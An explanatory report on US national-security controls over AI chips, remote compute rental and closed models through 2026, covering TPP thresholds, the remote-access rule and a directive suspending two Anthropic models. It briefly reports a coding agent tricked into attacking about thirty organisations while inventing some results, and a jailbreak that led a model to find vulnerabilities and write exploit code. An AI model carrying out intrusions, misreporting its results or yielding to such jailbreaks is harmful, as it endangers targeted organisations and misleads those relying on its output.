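# How national-security controls shape access to AI compute and open-weight models

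## Compute, model weights and the three instruments of state control

National-security controls on artificial intelligence are the laws, licences and spending decisions that governments use to decide who may obtain AI chips, who may use or work on the most capable models, and which projects receive public money. The United States began the current series of controls in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules for commercial technology, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. By November 2026, US controls also covered renting chips in data centres abroad and, in one case, using finished models. These controls affect how many companies and countries can build the most advanced AI, as well as the future of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

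### Chips, clusters and the cost of training

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, can perform close to 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Newer chips are faster, but analysts still use "H100-equivalents" as the unit when they add up different chips.

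One chip would take centuries to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them in a cluster inside a data centre. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 16,384 H100s, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. By May 2026 the largest single site, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The site with the most power capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Amazon runs it for the AI developer Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that San Diego uses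 on average.

Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The term "parameters" covers the weights and a few other adjustable values. In training, software feeds the network text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts the next token, and after each error the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode the model's abilities. Inference means using the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the network generates an answer to a user's question, one token at a time.

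The compute that training needs follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. For each token, the forward pass through the network, which makes the prediction, takes about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the correction to each weight, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

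For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The shortcut is fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost the size of the example, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6 per cent. Someone who does not know the number of tokens can get a similar figure by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved (usually between 20 and 60 per cent). The same calculation also gives the length of a run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16,384 H100s would need about 64 days for the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the example.

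The European Union's AI Act uses these counts to regulate general-purpose models. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act accept either method of estimation, within an error margin of 30 per cent. The leading developers passed that threshold long ago. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, some 26 times the worked example, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, although about half of them, including many of the newest, have no published figure or estimate.

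Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that part. The formula also leaves out compute used after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Training compute is therefore a weaker guide to what a model can do than it was a few years ago.

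Inference needs only the forward pass, so a 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, not counting those needed to read the question. One H100 at peak speed can do this in less than a second. But OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training. A government that limits a company's supply of chips therefore limits both the models the company can train and the number of customers it can serve. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so rules on renting chips matter as much as rules on selling them.

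### What a user can do with a model

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model. The developer can keep the file private and sell access to the model, publish the file, or publish it along with everything used to make it.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query it | Yes, through the supplier's service | Yes | Yes |
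| Run it privately | No | Yes, with enough chips | Yes, with enough chips |
| Alter it | Only within the options the supplier offers | Yes, by further training or by editing the weights | Yes, and also by changing the data and training again |
| Audit it | Only by testing its answers | Weights and internal activity, but not the training data | Weights, code and training data |
| Keep it after the supplier withdraws | No | Yes | Yes |

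Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) strictly defines an open-weight model as one whose developer publishes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A researcher can then see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, whereas a closed service may show only the answer.

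Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but most are not, because their training data and training code stay private. A user can change an open-weight model but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. The Open Source Initiative maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, and its AI definition asks for "sufficiently detailed data information", not necessarily the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) therefore reserves "fully open source" for releases that include the training data as well. The Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) meets that test because its developers released the weights and code under a permissive licence and every training dataset is public.

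Some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses or charge large companies. A developer that charges for access or use does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, and the European Commission applies this rule even if the licence is free for academics and only businesses pay. Prohibitions on use are hard to enforce once people have the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

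The last row of the table matters most for security policy. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that the developer loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy. Whoever holds a copy can also remove its safeguards through further training and pass the result on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse that decision. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped produce the framework.

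A user of a closed model depends on the supplier and the supplier's government for access, whereas no government can remotely disable weights already on a user's own computers. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for everyone after the Commerce Department required licences for foreign access to them. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

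### Export controls, vetting and state money

Building a leading model requires data, specialised labour and compute, which now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to acquire, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments have separate instruments for controlling compute, labour and money, but these mostly don't cover data.

Export controls apply to compute and, increasingly, to the models themselves. A government decides where chips and models may go by requiring a licence for sales abroad and granting or refusing it. Chips suit this kind of control unusually well, for four reasons given in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): large clusters are easy to detect, a seller can keep a physical object from a buyer, officials can count computing power, and very few firms make the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the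 machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Weights lack most of the properties that make chips controllable, since a person can easily copy a file and send it anywhere. Governments have nevertheless begun to treat models as exports. The United States did so in the June 2026 directive, and China has proposed its own controls in a draft catalogue.

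Clearances and vetting control which people get access. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information, and in the United States normally only citizens can get one. Vetting is the broader practice of checking someone's background, nationality and foreign ties before giving them access to sensitive research, hardware or weights. Both governments and companies do it. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, US export law can also treat this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a "deemed export". The scarce input that all these controls restrict is expertise, and the field recruits from all over the world.

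State-backed capital governs which projects get built. It includes grants, loans, guarantees, share purchases and investments by sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's own money. State money makes projects affordable once a chip licence or clearance permits them, and the sums are now beyond most private investors. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Governments can also attach conditions to their money, such as where a data centre is built or who may use it.

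### The reasons governments give

Military use comes first in the official account. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, the US government argues that foreign companies could use American chips to train models that support military and intelligence work. It lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". A further purpose is to protect the older controls. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials explain that a company barred from buying chips could otherwise rent them in a third country. ("Super Intelligence" is the present administration's term for AI.)

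Concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks now rests on a reported case as well as forecasts. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks by itself, into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and succeeded in a small number of intrusions. It also invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work.

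Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It remains uncertain how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds people back.

Theft of technology can mean copying the weights, which gives the thief a trained model without paying to train it. It can also mean distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation is an ordinary technique, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to distill their models on a large scale. USCC regards this as a way around the chip controls, because training the student takes less compute than training the teacher did.

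### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the restrictions to more chips and more countries.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 2025: Anthropic discloses an espionage campaign that its coding agent largely carried out.
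- June 2026: The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models.
- July 2026: The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.
- November 2026: BIS issues its rule on remote access to AI chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

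## When selling or renting chips counts as an export

A single AI chip may need one US licence to leave the country where it was made, another if a dealer resells it across a border and, since 19 November 2026, another if a data centre abroad rents it to certain customers. These rules are in BIS's Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which are changes in who uses an item, or for what purpose, within one foreign country. An in-country transfer can require a licence even if the chip never moves.

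### Destination, end use, headquarters and origin

A control by destination applies to every buyer in a listed country, from an arms maker to a hospital. The United States sorts countries into groups, and the chip rules are strictest for group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules add Macau by name.

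An end-use control depends on what someone will do with the chip, and it can apply anywhere in the world. It applies to a seller who has "knowledge" of the restricted use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the use will occur, so a seller gains no protection by choosing not to ask how the chip will be used.

Since 17 November 2023, companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau have needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they take delivery. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that the requirement extends to their foreign subsidiaries, so a Beijing company still needs a licence if it buys through an office in Kuala Lumpur.

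TSMC makes most of the chips in question in Taiwan, and US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers a foreign-made item if specified US technology or software helped to produce it, or if the factory's main equipment depends on such technology. In October 2023 BIS used the rule against two Chinese AI chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, by adding them to the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign organisations. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, then needed a US licence to deliver chips to these entities, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. The licence requirement applies even to foundries with no American owner.

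### Total processing performance

BIS needs a measure of chip power that a manufacturer cannot easily design around. Since October 2023 it has used total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, and the 2 counts both operations. Manufacturers' advertised speeds usually include both already, so the quick method is to multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits. The speed must be for "dense" calculations, which don't skip zeros. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

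An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same.

The main control entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without this second test, a company could split a powerful design into several small chips, each below 4,800, and connect them in the data centre. A lower band covers some weaker data-centre chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for those of moderate density.

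### Changing rules, 2022 to 2026

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It controlled only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China with slower links but most of the original arithmetic speed. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, introduced TPP and performance density, and extended the licence requirement to more countries to make resale to China harder.

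The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered the whole world, dividing countries into three groups that the press called tiers. The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have obtained chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau would have faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials would have refused an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. All other countries, including Brazil, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier. Each would have had a national allowance of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Outside that allowance, a buyer could have ordered up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, and approved data-centre companies could have imported far more.

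Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced it would not enforce it.

The announcement left companies unsure whether the headquarters-based control still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the older regulations. According to Quartz (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting, the question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the control had applied all along.

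Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. TPP measures only arithmetic. The H20 was still useful for inference, in which a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, because its memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for H20 sales to China. Such a letter binds the company that receives it without any public rule. By August the government had agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia had agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue.

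In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same TPP as an H100 and more memory. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. An applicant must show that the sale will not reduce production capacity for US customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. BIS's rule text also requires a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

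These terms appear to still be in effect, since BIS's *News and Updates* shows no further announcement on the H200 up to 16 November 2026. The policy covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000, which excludes the Blackwell generation.

### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips in third countries. BIS had said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was outside the export regulations. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the interim final rule narrows this position without wholly reversing it.

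The rule requires a licence for the chips but not for the rental service itself. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power (more than 12,000,000 TPP in total) to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. News reports such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a fair summary of its effect on large customers.

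For the H100, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Nvidia sells its largest Blackwell systems in racks of 72 chips, so five racks exceed the limit. Because the limit is fixed, each faster generation of chips will reach it with fewer units.

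A company that stays under the limit can't train a leading model in any reasonable time. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take almost four years to perform the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations of the 400-billion-parameter example, compared with 64 days on Meta's 16,384 chips. But the company could run a sizeable inference business, since at the same efficiency 760 H100s could in theory produce several hundred 1,000-token answers a second from that model.

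The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't split one large cluster between two buildings to stay below the limit. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Those sites would be poorly suited to training a large model, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly, but they could answer different users' questions quite well. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them overseas.

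If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips and the service then passes the limit, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a licence, even if they had no role in the original purchase. The rule also sets aside the usual *de minimis* allowance, which exempts foreign-made products from US control if only a small part of their value is American. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the controls by building a controlled chip into a foreign server.

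Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". It will consider each application on its merits. Qualifying shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December 2026 to arrive. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users of shops and social media, because BIS does not see the same threat in them.

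### Five more countries, and the foundries

The second part of the rule restricts chips by destination. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the end user or quantity. The rule says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The rule also restores the 2023 licence requirements for the countries already on BIS's lists.

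Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence for the five countries if the seller reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion does not cover the control on remote access, which applies to both American and foreign data-centre companies.

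A third part concerns foundries and the companies that package finished chips. A January 2025 rule requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless its designer has approved status or the facts show otherwise. The new rule gives designers in countries that need a chip licence fewer ways to overcome this presumption, to stop companies from those countries having their own powerful chips made abroad. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of closed models.

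### Applying the rule

The table applies the two licence requirements to six cases. It assumes that the Chinese tenant rents the chips and does not use them for a commercial recommender system.

| Case | Licence to bring new chips in? | Licence because of remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia; a Chinese tenant rents 500 H100s | Yes | No (7.9 million TPP) |
| The same centre; the tenant rents 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes (15.8 million TPP) |
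| The same centre; the tenant rents 500 B200s | Yes | Yes (18 million TPP) |
| US-owned data centre in Malaysia; a Chinese tenant rents 1,000 H100s | No, if the seller reports | Yes |
| Brazilian university buys 64 H100s for its own research | Yes | No |
| The same university rents 64 H100s from a US-owned data centre in Brazil | No, if the seller reports | No |

The Malaysian owner needs a licence for new chips even without a Chinese tenant. If it rents to a Chinese tenant, it must also track the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips that tenant uses. If the tenant moves from 500 H100s to 500 B200s, the number of chips stays the same but the TPP more than doubles and exceeds the limit. If the tenant instead buys the chips and places them in the Malaysian building, the control based on where the buyer is headquartered applies from the first chip.

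It is less clear how the rule treats several small Chinese tenants. Suppose two unrelated companies rent 400 H100s each. Each is well below 12,000,000 TPP, but together they exceed it. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster advises clients to comment on how the rule adds up computing power. Until BIS answers, a cautious operator would count the two tenants together.

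American ownership removes one of the two licences in Malaysia. It makes more difference to the Brazilian university, which has no Chinese connection and wants only 64 chips, or about 1 million TPP. The university needs a licence to own the chips but not to rent them from an American company next door. Argentina is not on the lists, so a university there could buy them without a licence.

The rule does not apply when a company buys a chip and installs it in the United States. The chip has not left the country, so no export, reexport or in-country transfer takes place. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

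### Smuggling and enforcement

Estimates of chip smuggling vary because the people who know its scale have reason to hide it. Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about one and a half times the computing load of the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana.

Part of the evidence that servers reach China through third countries is public. China's trade statistics show imports of servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The gap is consistent with heavy traffic through third countries, but the category includes ordinary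 servers, which need no licence.

To distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the shipments by the number of units. Goods that arrive through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate the value visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for the year. This is good evidence that AI servers reach China through Southeast Asia, but weaker evidence for the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which rests largely on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Trade statistics also can't distinguish a smuggled server from a licensed one, and licensed sales of H200-class chips became possible in January 2026.

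The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion. US officials suspect it of passing chips to China. An investigation into the company was under way when BIS issued the remote-access rule, but the rule does not mention it.

BIS's published penalties show that it can punish large companies, though often years later. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipments to China in 2021 and 2022, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. In July 2025, the design-software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million. In June 2026, Bosch, which had reported itself, agreed to pay $36 million for sales to Huawei. None of the three cases involved AI chips. All three companies were easy to find and had reputations to protect, unlike a trading company that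 is set up for a few shipments and can close the next month.

Remote access is even harder to police, because customs officers have nothing to inspect. The rule leaves much of this work to chip sellers, foundries and data centres, which must investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. BIS therefore depends on records from companies that earn money from those customers. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks whether the government can show that the new rules will improve its tracking of chips, and how it will measure success.

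### The dispute over the rule

Supporters mainly argue that the law should be consistent and treat renting a chip like buying it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

The law is still not fully consistent. BIS will weigh each application to rent B200s to a Chinese company in a third country, but an application to sell B200s to the same company in China faces a presumption of denial. In practice, officials may refuse both.

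Soon after the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Korean press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of this disruption is intended, since the rule exists to end large rentals to Chinese companies. But the halted shipments also affect buyers who have no Chinese customers and must now wait for a licence.

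BIS used an "interim final" rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Comments remain open until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Morrison Foerster finds that the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier rentals, which worries operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

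The rule's choice of countries has the weakest public justification. Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence and that an electronics industry or a busy port does not prove that a government tolerates smuggling. The trade figures support concern about Malaysia and Indonesia, and the Megaspeed case supports concern about Singapore, but neither explains why Brazil is included. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is reexport from the United States, and a licence requirement for five other countries would do little to reduce that.

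Diplomacy also affects which countries face controls. In July 2026, four months before the new requirements for Singapore and Brazil, the Commerce Department allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive chips without a licence, under an agreement that includes Emirati investment in American data centres.

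## When using a closed model counts as an export

The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips that leave the United States or change their use abroad. That method does not work for a closed model in a Virginia data centre, because a customer in Toronto who queries it only sends and receives text, and the chips and weights stay in Virginia. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export law to cut foreigners off from two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, US export controls on AI had covered chips and, nominally, model weights.

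### Sending weights, showing them and answering queries

Sending a model's weights to another country is an export in the ordinary sense. BIS has long applied the term to software that a company ships or transmits abroad, or offers for download there, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An export needs a licence only if the regulations restrict the item, the destination or the user. Before January 2025, the control list had no entry for weights.

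The deemed-export rule applies to people in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. A deemed export counts as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. It requires a "release", meaning that the person actually learns something about the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS narrowed this term in 2016, when it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that merely potential access is not one. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

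Under the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, and another of 2011, letting a foreigner use software on an American server was neither kind of export, provided that the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. American companies have relied on these opinions to sell online software around the world. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology, but the bill had not become law by June.

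### Classification 4E091

BIS created the first control on weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The control list gives each type of item a code, and the new code, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Using the estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens:

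10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with less than half of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the control would not have covered the model anyway because anyone can download it. By Our World in Data's highest estimate, training GPT-6 Astra took more than nine times the threshold.

The control applied to copies of the weights. A developer would have had to consider it before installing a covered model in a foreign data centre, but it would not have affected a foreign customer who queried a model hosted in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered in certain countries wanted to train a model large enough to fall under 4E091.

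At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, Congress's audit office, GAO, examined BIS's May 2025 announcement and found that it was not a final repeal, so the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury notes that GAO did count the instruction not to enforce the rule as a rule itself under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted it. The classification therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 22 months, until the rule of 19 November 2026 removed it.

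### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

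Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They worded their prompts so that the model identified several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts differ on what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber-weapon operable. Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding.

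At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. Lutnick required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

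Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough, because the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, some of whom worked for Anthropic or its American customers. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including US citizens, and left its older models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

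Anthropic later tested whether other models could match the jailbreak's results. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in publishing the results. But the Commerce Department declined to comment when Bloomberg reported the letter, so outsiders had no official evidence to compare with Anthropic's.

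On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. The new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, probably came back first because it went to a short list of known organisations, whereas almost anyone could open a Fable account. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

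Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

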